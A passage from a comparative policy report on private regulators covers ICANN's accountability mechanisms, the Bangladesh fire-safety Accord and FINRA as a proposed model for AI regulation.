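| Reject a budget or a strategic plan | 4 |
| Approve the sale of nearly all ICANN's assets | 4 |
| Recall the whole board except the president | 4 |

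A group that picked a director can also remove that director by a three-quarters vote of its own, after a public forum.

Rejecting a decision can take 70 days. After the board gives notice, anyone has 21 days to petition one of the five groups, under that group's own rules. If the group accepts the petition in that time, it has seven more days to find a second group that supports the petition, or the process ends. A public forum follows within 21 days, and the groups then have another 21 days to decide.

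A group that does not answer in time is counted as abstaining, which favours the board. If three groups want to reject a budget and the other two do not answer, the budget stands. The thresholds stop one faction from paralysing ICANN, but they make a board decision much easier to defend than to overturn. FSC's chambers instead weaken those in charge, since any one chamber can block a motion.

The association also can't write policy or propose a bylaw. As BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* points out, no one can act on a complaint about delay or poor management unless it fits one of the listed powers.

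### The reviews that stopped

The Empowered Community has used its power of approval several times. All five of its groups agreed to a new board committee in 2017, and it approved further changes to fundamental bylaws in 2023 and July 2026. It has tried to use its powers against the board only twice, both times over the same subject.

The bylaws require a team from the community to review ICANN's accountability and transparency at least every five years. The third team reported in May 2020. The board put off the fourth review in 2024 and again in May 2025, and set up a review of the review system. In June 2025 ALAC petitioned for a community request to reconsider. According to *ICANN’s mighty overlord flexes on transparency* (Murphy, 2025), this was the first such attempt by any group since 2016.

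No second group supported the petition. The ccNSO shared the concern about delays but thought the community should work out which reviews it needed before starting another. Domain Incite reported that the GNSO's council put off its vote until August, after the deadline.

In May 2026 the board approved a bylaw amendment that formally paused the duty to start these reviews. CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures* attributes the pause to overlapping reviews, the community's workload and delays in carrying out earlier recommendations. ALAC petitioned to reject the amendment, objecting in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that the board was changing the rule only after long failing to follow it. The pause could last 24 months, followed by 90 days' grace and about a year for the review itself, so the next report might not appear until September 2029,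 nine years after the last. ALAC also accused ICANN of putting the sale of new endings, which brings in money, ahead of its duties.

Again, nobody joined the petition. *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period* (Wheeler, 2026), a series of staff notices, records that it lapsed on 8 June and that no group had challenged the year's budgets.

The groups that declined had a reasonable case, since a fourth review has limited use while ICANN is still working through the third. But the board missed a deadline in its own constitution, and the body created to enforce that constitution never discussed the missed deadline in a forum. A working group now proposes an accountability review every five years and a review of ICANN's structure every fifteen. According to Domain Brief's *Eine ICANN-Arbeitsgruppe will die Überprüfungen auf zwei feste Formate reduzieren*, comments on the draft close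 on 22 December 2026 and the final report is due by March 2027. The board will then decide whether to accept the new timetable for reviews of its own work.

### Independent review

A single company can challenge ICANN without persuading any of the five groups. Under the Independent Review Process, any person or organisation can bring a claim if an act or omission by ICANN's board or staff broke ICANN's articles or bylaws and directly harmed them. The process does not cover claims about internet addresses, technical protocol settings or the managers of country endings.

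Three panellists hear the case. Each side picks one and those two pick the third, if possible from a standing panel of legal experts. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution, an arbitration body, runs the proceedings. The panel examines the facts afresh and decides whether ICANN followed its own articles and bylaws. But if the claim concerns directors' duties to the corporation, the panel can't replace a reasonable business judgement with its own.

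ICANN pays the running costs, and each side normally pays its own lawyers. The decision is meant to be final and binding. If the board rejects it, the winner can ask a court to enforce it.

This is stronger than anything at ISO, FSC or the IASB, where complaints about procedure mostly end up before another part of the same organisation. But ICANN approved its first standing panel, of twelve people, only in January 2024, about a decade after its bylaws first called for one. Murphy (2024), in *ICANN picks its first ever Supreme Court*, adds that Jones Day, the law firm that defends ICANN in these cases, was also drafting the legal language of the new rules.

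The requirement of direct harm also makes some of ICANN's failures hard to challenge. A company that loses a contract can easily show harm, but when ICANN skips an accountability review, everyone loses a little and it is hard to say who has been injured. The Empowered Community doesn't have to prove harm, but it needs three groups to bring a claim.

### The .xxx case

The first full test of independent review came before the 2016 reforms. In 2004 a company called ICM Registry applied to run .xxx, an ending for pornography. ICANN's rules for that round required each ending to serve a "sponsored community", and ICM proposed adult businesses willing to follow a code of conduct. In June 2005 ICANN's board voted to let its staff negotiate a contract.

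Religious campaigners in the United States then organised a mass protest. In August the Commerce Department wrote to ICANN about the thousands of messages it had received and asked for more time, as did the chair of the GAC. Many pornography companies opposed .xxx too, because they feared that governments would force them to use it. In March 2007 the board rejected the application by nine votes to five. It said that ICM didn't meet the sponsorship requirement and that ICANN might have to police content.

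ICM filed for independent review in 2008. Much of the case concerned what the board had decided in June 2005. ICM argued that the board had found the sponsorship requirement met, and so couldn't reopen the question later just because governments were unhappy. ICANN replied that it had only agreed to negotiate. It also asked the panel to defer to the board.

The panel, led by Stephen Schwebel, a former president of the International Court of Justice, ruled in February 2010. It refused to defer to the board. By two to one, it held that the board had found in 2005 that the requirement was met, and that reversing this finding was inconsistent with applying documented policies neutrally and fairly. But it also held that its own ruling was only advisory.

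ICANN followed the ruling anyway. It reopened the application in June 2010 and approved the contract in March 2011, though the GAC had said that .xxx had no active support from governments. The .xxx domain went live that year, seven years after ICM applied.

ICANN gave way even though it had no legal duty to. One likely reason is that it was trying to persuade the world it could manage without the American government, and ignoring a former president of the World Court would have made that harder. ICM could also afford years of litigation, which few of the people affected by ICANN's decisions can.

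### Winning a case without winning the name

The 2016 bylaws made panel rulings binding and let claimants challenge staff as well as the board, but gave panels little power to decide what should happen next. A panel can declare that ICANN broke its rules and recommend that ICANN suspend a decision in the meantime.

In 2021 a panel found that ICANN had treated the registry company Afilias unfairly in a contest over .web, which Afilias (2021) announced as a victory. The panel left ICANN to decide whether the rival bidder, funded by Verisign, had broken the rules. According to a blog post hostile to Afilias, CircleID's *IRP Panel Sanctions Afilias, Clears the Way for ICANN to Decide .web* (2021), the panel later penalised the company for asking it to reconsider parts of its decision. The case had already taken more than two years, although ICANN's bylaws set a target of six months.

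The registrar Namecheap won a panel ruling over ICANN's removal of price caps on .org and .info names. ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024) shows that the board paid Namecheap's award in January 2023 but was still considering the panel's nonbinding recommendations in November 2024.

CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* complains that applicants can win these cases and still not get the domain ending they applied for. This is a weakness for applicants, but there is a good reason for it. A panel that awarded endings itself would be taking over ICANN's job, and other bidders may have a better claim. DotConnectAfrica, for example, won a review over .africa in 2015 but then lost the ending to a rival that had the African Union's support.

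### The sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports internet standards and access, agreed to sell the company that runs .org. Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, was to pay $1.135 billion. Charities held many of the more than ten million names ending in .org. ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices less than five months earlier, so a profit-seeking owner could charge charities any price for addresses they had used for decades.

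ICANN's contract with the registry required ICANN's consent to a change of control. The Empowered Community had no power to approve or reject such a deal. The ASO tried to get involved and asked for ICANN's records on how it would decide. ICANN refused, and its general counsel replied that the ASO's right to inspect records covered only financial records and board minutes, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*. The site noted that a member of the public could in some ways ask for more under ICANN's ordinary disclosure policy.

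Opposition came from outside instead. Hundreds of non-profits signed a petition, members of Congress wrote letters, and protesters gathered at ICANN's office in Los Angeles. Ethos offered to limit price rises to an average of 10 percent a year for eight years and to set up a council to protect .org users. In January 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, asked ICANN for documents about the sale. He had the authority because his office supervises charitable corporations in the state, including ICANN. On 15 April, as the board prepared to decide, he urged it to refuse consent and said his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect the non-profit community.

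The board postponed its decision, then refused on 30 April. It objected that the registry would change from a non-profit into a company that had to serve its investors and would take on $360 million of debt, and that the proposed safeguards were untested. Ethos complained that ICANN had gone beyond its role, which Ethos saw as limited to checking that the registry would stay secure and reliable.

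ICANN's own procedures mattered. It could stop the sale only because of the consent clause, and it had extended its review and asked for more information before Becerra's April letter arrived. But the mechanisms created in 2016 contributed almost nothing. The letter seems to have strongly influenced the board, since the refusal came two weeks later and repeated several of Becerra's concerns. It also meant that approving the sale could bring a lawsuit from the state as well as bad publicity. The attorney general probably took an interest because of the protests. Nobody can know how the directors would have voted without him, but they had just lifted the price limits against overwhelming public comment, so they were not obvious defenders of .org's users.

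### Who can overrule ICANN now

Defenders of the transition can point out that the worst predictions were wrong. The root zone has kept working, and governments have not taken over ICANN. Governments hold one of five positions in the Empowered Community, and special rules can exclude them from disputes over the board's adoption of their own advice. Ending the contract also removed the best argument for moving ICANN's work to the United Nations. Defenders add that the community's powers can be effective even if unused, because a board that knows it can be dismissed behaves more carefully. This is plausible but hard to test, since few decisions would be rejected whether the board was careful or nobody was watching it.

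Some critics doubt that the five groups represent the people they speak for. ALAC claims to represent the interests of more than six billion internet users, almost none of whom have heard of it. CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage* argues that participation in internet governance is wrongly treated as a mandate, and favors basing binding decisions on the accountability of network operators instead. The criticism is fair, but the proposal would give more power to the companies that ICANN's rules affect most directly. They already have a strong position, because fees from registries and registrars provide most of ICANN's income.

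The record since 2016 supports a narrower criticism. A company with a specific grievance and money for lawyers can hold ICANN to account fairly well, but the duties ICANN owes to everyone are poorly enforced. NTIA could have raised a missed review with ICANN directly and had a contract it could withhold, whereas ALAC had to find an ally within a week to pursue the matter.

ICANN also hasn't shown that a private body can do without any government, which matters for the AI companies that have decided to go ahead without federal oversight. American courts can enforce rulings against ICANN, and California's attorney general helped to stop its most controversial decision. To the governments of Brazil or Iran, this may look like a smaller version of the old complaint, because the attorney general can threaten ICANN with legal action over .org, while other governments, whose charities also use .org,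 can only send advice.

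## The Bangladesh Accord: safety commitments enforceable by arbitration

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a contract in which clothing brands promised trade unions that they would make their suppliers' factories safe. The brands and unions signed it in May 2013, three weeks after a building full of garment factories collapsed near Dhaka. The Accord's arbitrators could hear complaints against the companies that had agreed to follow its rules, whereas ICANN's review panels hear complaints against ICANN, which makes the rules.

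### What the audits missed

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building with shops and a bank at the bottom and five garment factories above. Large cracks appeared on 23 April 2013, and everyone left. The bank kept its staff away the next day, but factory managers ordered their workers back in, and the building fell that morning. The collapse killed 1,134 workers, according to the economist Laura Boudreau in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). Labour organisations had counted at least 128 deaths and 1,866 injuries in Bangladesh's garment industry in the year before the collapse.

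Many large buyers had codes of conduct and inspected their suppliers. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories in Rana Plaza under a scheme that European retailers used, but they didn't check whether the building was structurally sound. Auditors also missed hazards they were supposed to check. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises textile factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, weeks after auditors had certified the factory against the SA8000 labour standard.

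Commercial auditors had the same conflict of interest as FSC's certifiers, but honest audits alone wouldn't have made the factories safe. The buyer usually received the report in private, so the workers might never learn what the auditor had found. The buyer could keep ordering from an unsafe factory, or demand repairs while pushing for a price too low to cover them.

Unions and campaign groups had drafted a binding alternative by March 2012. The Clean Clothes Campaign, which took part in the talks, recounts in its history of the Accord that Gap helped write the draft but pulled out that October and kept its own monitoring. The campaign objected that company monitoring had no transparency, gave workers no role and did not commit companies to paying suppliers enough to run a safe factory, and the Accord dealt with all three objections.

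### What the brands promised

The Accord's first signatories were forty brands, two global union federations (IndustriALL and UNI) and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed, according to *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a short history by the International Accord, which now runs the scheme.

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) set up a steering committee to manage the programme. Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats, up to three each, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair. One union seat went to a Bangladeshi union. Factory owners and the government could join only an advisory board.

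The committee hired a chief inspector, who couldn't also work for a company, union or factory. The committee couldn't interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. Each brand paid into a common fund for inspections in proportion to how much it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. Because factories neither hired nor paid the inspector, they couldn't look for a more lenient one.

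Suppose an inspector finds that a factory's staircase has no fire doors, so smoke from one floor would fill the only way out. The contract sets out what happens next:

1. The inspector reports to the managers, the factory's safety committee, any union there and the brands within two weeks, and publishes the report within six.
2. The brands that buy from the factory require it to install the doors by a fixed date. They must also agree prices that make the work affordable, or help in another way, such as with a loan.
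3. If the factory has to close for the work, the brands require it to keep paying its workers for up to six months. Workers who reasonably believe that the building is unsafe can refuse to enter it without losing pay.
4. If the owner won't install the doors, the brands send a notice and a warning, and then stop buying.
5. If a brand doesn't do its part, a union can complain to the steering committee, which has 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side can appeal to arbitrators, and a court in the brand's home country can enforce their decision.

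The last step, arbitration, separates the Accord from a code of conduct. Only companies and unions voted on the committee, so it could easily split three to three, and the unions needed another way to resolve disputes.

A brand could also have avoided these commitments by moving its orders to another country, so the Accord required brands to keep buying at least as much from their main Bangladeshi factories for two years. The requirement applied only if the business was "commercially viable", which left brands a lot of discretion.

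### The companies' own scheme

Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord. Boudreau, citing reporting from the time, says they objected to the unions' participation and to binding arbitration. Instead they set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, after talks chaired by former US senators George Mitchell and Olympia Snowe. Its 29 members, including Walmart, Gap, Target and Costco, accounted for most North American clothing imports from Bangladesh.

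| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to the agreement | Brands and unions | Brands |
| Unions' share of decisions | Half the votes on the steering committee | No equal share |
| Unions' power over a brand that breaks its promises | Binding arbitration | None under the agreement |
| Penalty for a factory that refuses repairs | Loss of the signatories' business | Suspension by all members |
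| Right to refuse unsafe work | From the start, if the worker has good reason to think the work unsafe | From April 2014, if the worker has good reason to fear imminent and serious danger to life |
| First term | Five years, followed by new agreements | About five years, ending in December 2018 |

The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Alliance for Bangladesh Workers Safety* describes the Alliance as legally binding too, but the Alliance's members had made their promises to one another. The Worker Rights Consortium, an American monitoring group that supported the Accord, argues in *Questions and Answers on the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety* (2019) that a safety programme works only if the agreement binds brands to worker representatives, who can enforce it and share in daily decisions.

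A factory without fire doors could have lost its customers under either the Accord or the Alliance. The Alliance suspended 179 factories over its life, a large number for a scheme that covered 600 to 700. But if a brand in the Alliance paid a factory too little to afford the doors, no union could take the brand to arbitration.

### Two brands before the arbitrators

IndustriALL and UNI brought two cases against different brands in 2016. They argued that the brands hadn't made suppliers fix hazards in time or ensured that suppliers could afford the work. They also sought hazard pay for workers, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2017).

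The brands first tried to have the claims dismissed. In September 2017 the three arbitrators ruled that the cases could go ahead but ordered the brands' names kept secret, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). The court, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, administered both cases. It had planned a full hearing for March 2018, but one brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018.

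According to IndustriALL, the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, plus $300,000 to a union fund for supply chain workers. The terms of the first settlement are confidential. When the cases closed in July 2018, IndustriALL (2018) announced that the brands had paid more than $2.3 million towards repairs. That is close to the second brand's total alone, so it is little help in estimating what the first brand paid.

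Two million dollars across 150 factories is about $13,000 each, which wouldn't pay for much strengthening of a building's columns. The payments mattered more as a sign that a union could make a brand pay for hazards in factories the brand didn't own. Both brands settled after failing to block the cases, so they probably thought they might lose them.

The cases also had serious limits. No arbitrator ever decided whether a brand had broken the Accord, so nobody knows how low a price must be to count as a breach. Secrecy kept shoppers and investors from reacting, which removed much of the deterrent. Each case took over a year to settle, and the unions relied on a large law firm, Covington & Burling, which represented them for free, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*.

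The contract itself caused some of the trouble. Alford (2013), in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, welcomed the Accord but criticised the drafting of its arbitration clause. The clause didn't name a place for the arbitration or an institution to run it, so the two sides had to agree on both when they were already in dispute. The next version, in 2018, named The Hague and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, and the 2021 version added an optional faster procedure.

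### Repairs and safety committees

The Accord inspected more than 1,600 factories in its first five years. Together with the Alliance, it covered 60 to 70 percent of the industry, and the government was responsible for the rest. By the end of 2018, each scheme reported that its factories had completed about 90 percent of the repairs identified in the first inspections.

These rates are impressive, but they come from the schemes themselves and can hide a serious hazard. A factory with ten required repairs could replace nine exit signs, leave out the fire alarm and still reach 90 percent. *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), by Clean Clothes Campaign, Worker Rights Consortium and Maquila Solidarity Network, reports that nearly all factories under the Accord have passed 90 percent, but that some still lack adequate fire alarms or systems for putting out fires.

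Boudreau's trial gives independent evidence on the narrower question of whether the Alliance's programme made factory safety committees work. Since 2013 Bangladeshi law has required factories with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but the government rarely enforced the rule. The Alliance trained some committee members for two days, had each committee write an action plan, and checked for six months whether the committee was following it.

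Boudreau randomly assigned 84 factories, with nearly 92,000 workers in total, to two groups: 41 started the programme and 43 waited. The research team visited each factory at the start, after about five months and after nine or ten months. Four factories dropped out. The Alliance helped pay for the research but had no right to veto it.

The table gives the differences between the two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much factories normally vary.

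| Outcome | Second visit | Third visit |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Safety conditions and awareness | +0.16 | +0.08 (not statistically significant) |
| Job satisfaction and well-being | −0.14 | +0.07 (not statistically significant) |

The committees became more active. By the second visit, 56 percent of those in the programme had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 percent of the others. More workers used machines with proper guards and wore protective equipment. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, about 15 percent fewer workers sought medical care each day. Recorded injuries rose, though not by a statistically significant amount. Boudreau thinks workers had become more willing to report minor ones. Wages and employment showed no significant change, and there was no sign of a large loss in productivity.

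The programme didn't speed up building repairs, which often needed more money than a committee could obtain in a few months. It also did little where management was weak. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed half of the factories, but by only 0.08 in the other half, an increase that could be due to chance.

The research team also found that in 13 of 36 factories that had started the programme, the committee hadn't done a risk assessment by the second visit, although the Alliance's records showed one for all 13. A couple of these factories had falsified the document. Monitors missed this during six months of close attention, so a yearly audit is likely to miss more.

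### Which scheme worked better

The trial shows that buyers can improve compliance with a law the state barely enforces, and can do so without giving unions a vote. All 84 factories supplied Alliance members, so the trial can't show whether the Accord or the Alliance made factories safer, or how the same programme would have done under the Accord.

The two schemes' repair rates are weak evidence of which scheme worked better, even though both faced the same hazards in the same country and years. Brands chose which scheme to join, and their suppliers may have differed in size, age and wealth from the start. Some factories sold to members of both, so either scheme could have prompted a repair. The schemes also coordinated their work, and the Accord may have pushed the Alliance to do more. The Accord included a right to refuse unsafe work from the beginning, and the Alliance added a narrower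 version eleven months later. A company-run scheme with no union-backed rival might have done worse than the Alliance did. The years without another Rana Plaza don't show which scheme was more effective either, because disasters on that scale are too rare.

The Alliance's 179 suspensions count against the idea that companies will always go easy on their suppliers. But brands can be strict with suppliers comparatively easily, because the factory bears most of the cost and the brand can often buy elsewhere. The case for union power is stronger when a brand has to pay or change its own behaviour. The two settlements are direct evidence of that, but there are only two.

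The Alliance closed in December 2018, as planned, and 22 of its 29 members joined a successor called Nirapon. The Accord's unions, by contrast, kept negotiating new binding agreements, although they lost some control in Bangladesh.

### The factory owners get a vote

Under the Accord, foreign brands and unions decided which Bangladeshi factories could sell to much of Europe. Neither the owners who had to make the repairs nor the elected government had a vote on how the scheme worked. In Scharpf's terms, the scheme had weak input legitimacy, at least for everyone except brands and workers.

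Supporters reply that a brand may choose its own suppliers, and that an owner with a vote would help supervise the inspection of his own factory. The first argument is weak when some 200 brands drop a factory together, since it may have few other customers. The second argument is much stronger. Boudreau describes how owners resisted even the safety committees, and how the government took more than two years to publish the committees' rules.

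Factory owners had a fair complaint about money. The Accord made brands responsible for ensuring that repairs were affordable, but owners weren't parties to the contract and couldn't enforce this. They depended on unions to enforce it, as the unions did in the two arbitrations. A better design might let owners bring claims about prices without giving them any control over inspections.

Factory owners who had lost their customers went to court, and in 2018 the government threatened to shut the programme down. In 2019 the Accord's steering committee agreed to hand its Bangladeshi operations to a new body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, or RSC, which took over in June 2020. Owners share the RSC's board with brands and unions, which reduced the workers' side from half the votes to a third. In *BGMEA’s observations on the concerns of Accord Witness Signatories about RSC’s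 Functionality*, published in Textile Focus, the owners' association (BGMEA) defends this arrangement as giving everyone an equal voice.

*Backsliding Toward Disaster?*, a report by three campaign groups, argues that the RSC has become too lenient. The RSC expelled 24 factories in 2021, 12 in 2023 and only 5 in the first ten months of 2024. The decline could mean that factories are safer, but the RSC had also added an extra grace period for factories that seemed cooperative, and the minutes of a March 2023 board meeting record that it had become "much easier" for factories to get out of the warning process.

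The groups have long supported the original Accord and want the owners' power reduced, but their evidence on exports is harder to dispute because it rests on trade records. Until 2019, the brands stopped buying from every factory an expelled owner controlled. The owners' associations persuaded the steering committee to drop this rule by promising to withdraw an expelled factory's customs permit within four weeks. The groups found that withdrawal took more than 13 months on average. Of 57 factories expelled by October 2024, at least 44 were still exporting more than 60 days later. At least 13 were still shipping to brands that had signed the Accord, even though those brands had promised the unions that they would stop buying from expelled factories.

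### The scheme in 2026

The unions still have some leverage because brands need their signatures. In 2021, with the Accord about to expire and no binding replacement in place, IndustriALL and UNI gave notice that they would leave the RSC, according to Just Style. Later that year, brands signed a new agreement, the International Accord, which covers Bangladesh and, since 2023, Pakistan. By September 2026, the International Accord had 300 signatory brands, the most so far, buying from more than 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers.

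The scheme's expansion to Pakistan has raised the same dispute over who should regulate. *Who Controls Pakistan's Factories?* (Naqvi, 2026) calls for a balance between international safety standards and national oversight. The objection to international control has some force there, because the programme has no national governing body yet and the international steering committee is still in charge. Some brands also have doubts. More than 100 had renewed their commitment to Pakistan when IndustriALL published *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord*, but four, including Hugo Boss, said they wouldn't.

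A plan to widen the complaints system in Bangladesh has tested the owners' influence. Workers have filed more than 4,000 safety complaints, and in November 2025 the brands and unions wanted to let workers also complain about wages, contracts and severance pay. The Financial Express' *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025) reports that the BGMEA told its members not to answer complaints on these new subjects. By February 2026 the expansion was on hold, pending a slower rollout that the RSC's board had approved.

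The current agreements run until 31 December 2026. According to International Accord's *Information Pack for Brands and Retailers* (2026), the international framework and the Pakistan programme renew automatically for three years unless one side gives 90 days' notice. The pack lists the Bangladesh agreement only as "subject to renewal" and does not mention automatic renewal for it.

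## FINRA: the supervised self-regulator that AI companies took as a model

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, whereas clothing brands could refuse to sign the Bangladesh Accord, as several large American retailers did. FINRA is a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reviews its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

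FINRA is a national body rather than a transnational one, but it matters here because the main proposals for an industry-funded AI regulator copy it, including one that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. Congress has also used supervised self-regulatory organizations for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, as Thomas notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026).

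### Compulsory membership and supervised rules

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy. Hoefer adds that Congress didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983. Before then, a firm could answer directly to the SEC instead. Now a firm that FINRA expels can hardly stay in business as a broker, whereas a timber company that loses its FSC certificate can still sell timber.

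Member firms fund FINRA through fees, so it doesn't depend on Congress for its budget. A broker can't withhold these fees in protest, whereas the IASB's corporate donors can stop giving if they dislike a standard.

FINRA can't put most new rules into force without the SEC's approval. After FINRA's board approves a draft, the SEC publishes it for comment and has 45 days to approve or reject it, though it can extend that period to as many as 240 days. Fee changes and minor amendments can take effect at once, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

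The SEC can also add to, delete from or abolish an existing FINRA rule on its own initiative, whereas the EU can only delete words from an accounting standard. Thomas says the SEC rarely uses the power to edit.

### Half the board

FINRA's board has 22 members: eleven public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive. Public governors must have no material business relationship with a brokerage firm or an SRO. They hold only half the seats, so they can't win a contested vote without the chief executive or an industry governor. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board can have up to 25 members, with the industry's share fixed at ten seats. FINRA could therefore create a public majority by adding one public governor.

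Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. The board appoints the other governors from candidates that its nominating committee proposes. Neither investors nor the SEC chooses any governor, whereas the regulators on the IFRS Foundation's Monitoring Board approve every trustee.

Several public governors know the industry well. One used to be chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, and two used to run the SEC division that oversees brokers. Their experience helps them question FINRA's staff, but it also means that "public" describes their lack of current business ties more accurately than whom they represent. The board's chair, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of Raymond James, a brokerage group that FINRA regulates.

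### From an inspection to a federal court

Suppose a FINRA examiner finds that a brokerage firm has been taking unexplained fees from customers' accounts. If the firm won't settle, FINRA's enforcement staff file a complaint. A FINRA hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry hear the case as a panel, which can order a fine, repayment to customers or expulsion. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court.

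On appeal, the SEC can cancel or reduce a FINRA penalty but can't increase it. Only someone whom FINRA has penalised or shut out can appeal to the SEC. A customer who thinks FINRA was too lenient with a broker can complain to the SEC or bring a claim for compensation, but can't appeal.

### How the SEC's role grew

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 mostly left stock exchanges to govern themselves. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and in 1939 these brokers formed FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, wanted the government to keep its powers in reserve like a loaded shotgun "behind the door".

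An analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls what followed the "federalization" of self-regulation. In 1975 Congress made more SRO rules and disciplinary decisions subject to SEC approval or review. The SEC also gained more power to change those rules, write its own and enforce federal law directly, and it used informal pressure. The SROs kept their staff and much of the daily work, but the government increasingly decided what they could do.

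Cato accepts that some of this was justified, and the next major episode supports that concession. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market that the NASD then ran, were avoiding certain prices. Share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but in 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. The gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents instead of 12.5. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them again lost at least $250 to the dealer, instead of $125.

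After an investigation, the SEC reported in August 1996 that dealers had undue influence over the NASD, which had failed to police them. This capture happened even though the SEC had held strong supervisory powers over the NASD for two decades. By then the NASD had moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary. It also agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement over five years and to give outsiders at least half the seats on its board.

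FINRA dates from 2007, when the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms. Until then, many large firms had two rulebooks to follow and two sets of inspectors. The merger also changed how members voted, and some small firms sued, alleging that the NASD had misled them to win approval. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that they couldn't claim damages, because SROs are immune from such suits over their regulatory work. This leaves the SEC as the main route for a firm with a grievance against FINRA.

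### Madoff and Stanford

In December 2008 Bernard Madoff confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid existing investors with money from new ones. Madoff also owned a large brokerage. FINRA told senators in its *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that it or the NASD had examined the brokerage at least every other year for 20 years. The brokerage's trading had also been examined separately every year since 1997. FINRA maintained that the fraud was in Madoff's investment advice business, which it had no authority to inspect.

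That defence didn't cover the second case, Allen Stanford's fraud. It came to $7.2 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra must review its exam process for broker-dealers* (2009), and brokers at a FINRA member firm sold the certificates of deposit at the centre of it. FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, had received several warnings about the certificates between 2003 and 2005. Some staff doubted that certificates from a bank in Antigua counted as securities, and therefore that the NASD had authority to investigate.

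In April 2009 FINRA set up a special committee to find out what had gone wrong with its examinations. Its members were all public governors, and outside lawyers interviewed FINRA staff 60 times, according to the committee's report. Because criminal and civil cases were under way, the lawyers didn't speak to former employees or get information from the two firms or the SEC. The board hadn't asked the committee to comment on personnel.

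The committee recommended that FINRA make fraud detection a core part of every examination, improve its examiners' technology and seek wider jurisdiction. According to Investment Executive, it also recommended ending FINRA's near-total reliance on data from the firms it inspects. That reliance makes fraud harder to detect, because a firm that invents its customers' trades can also invent the records.

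FINRA published the report, and its chief executive, Richard Ketchum, promised to act on it. FINRA opened an office for fraud detection the same year. This was a better response than that of ICANN, whose board kept putting off the review of its own accountability. However, the public governors who investigated FINRA also helped to run it. FINRA didn't get authority over investment advisers, because a bill to put them under a self-regulatory organisation stalled in Congress in 2012.

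The SEC did no better, even though it had received detailed tips about Madoff from the analyst Harry Markopolos. The Senate Banking Committee examined the SEC's failure in *Senate Hearing 111-368* (2009). Madoff is therefore weak evidence that a government agency would have done FINRA's job better. The case is stronger evidence that a supervisor should not be expected to catch what the SRO misses, particularly when both rely on the same firm's records.

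### The private nondelegation doctrine

Brokers who want to escape FINRA's penalties can also make a constitutional argument based on the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars the federal government from giving a private body governmental power without supervising it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, traces the doctrine to two disputes over coal.

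In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers agree on minimum wages and maximum hours that bound the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised law under which boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

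The Court confirmed this approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company calculates the figures that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses to set how much telecoms firms pay into a fund for affordable service. The challengers complained that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court replied that the FCC's approval was enough, "regardless of how freely given", because nothing took effect without it.

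The judgment left more doubt about enforcement than about rules. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), investigates doping, fines people and can sue them. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, upheld the arrangement in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* because the FTC has the final say. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit disagreed. It held that the Authority, not the FTC, is in charge of enforcement, because the Authority can investigate and charge people without the FTC's permission and its penalties can take effect before the FTC reviews them.

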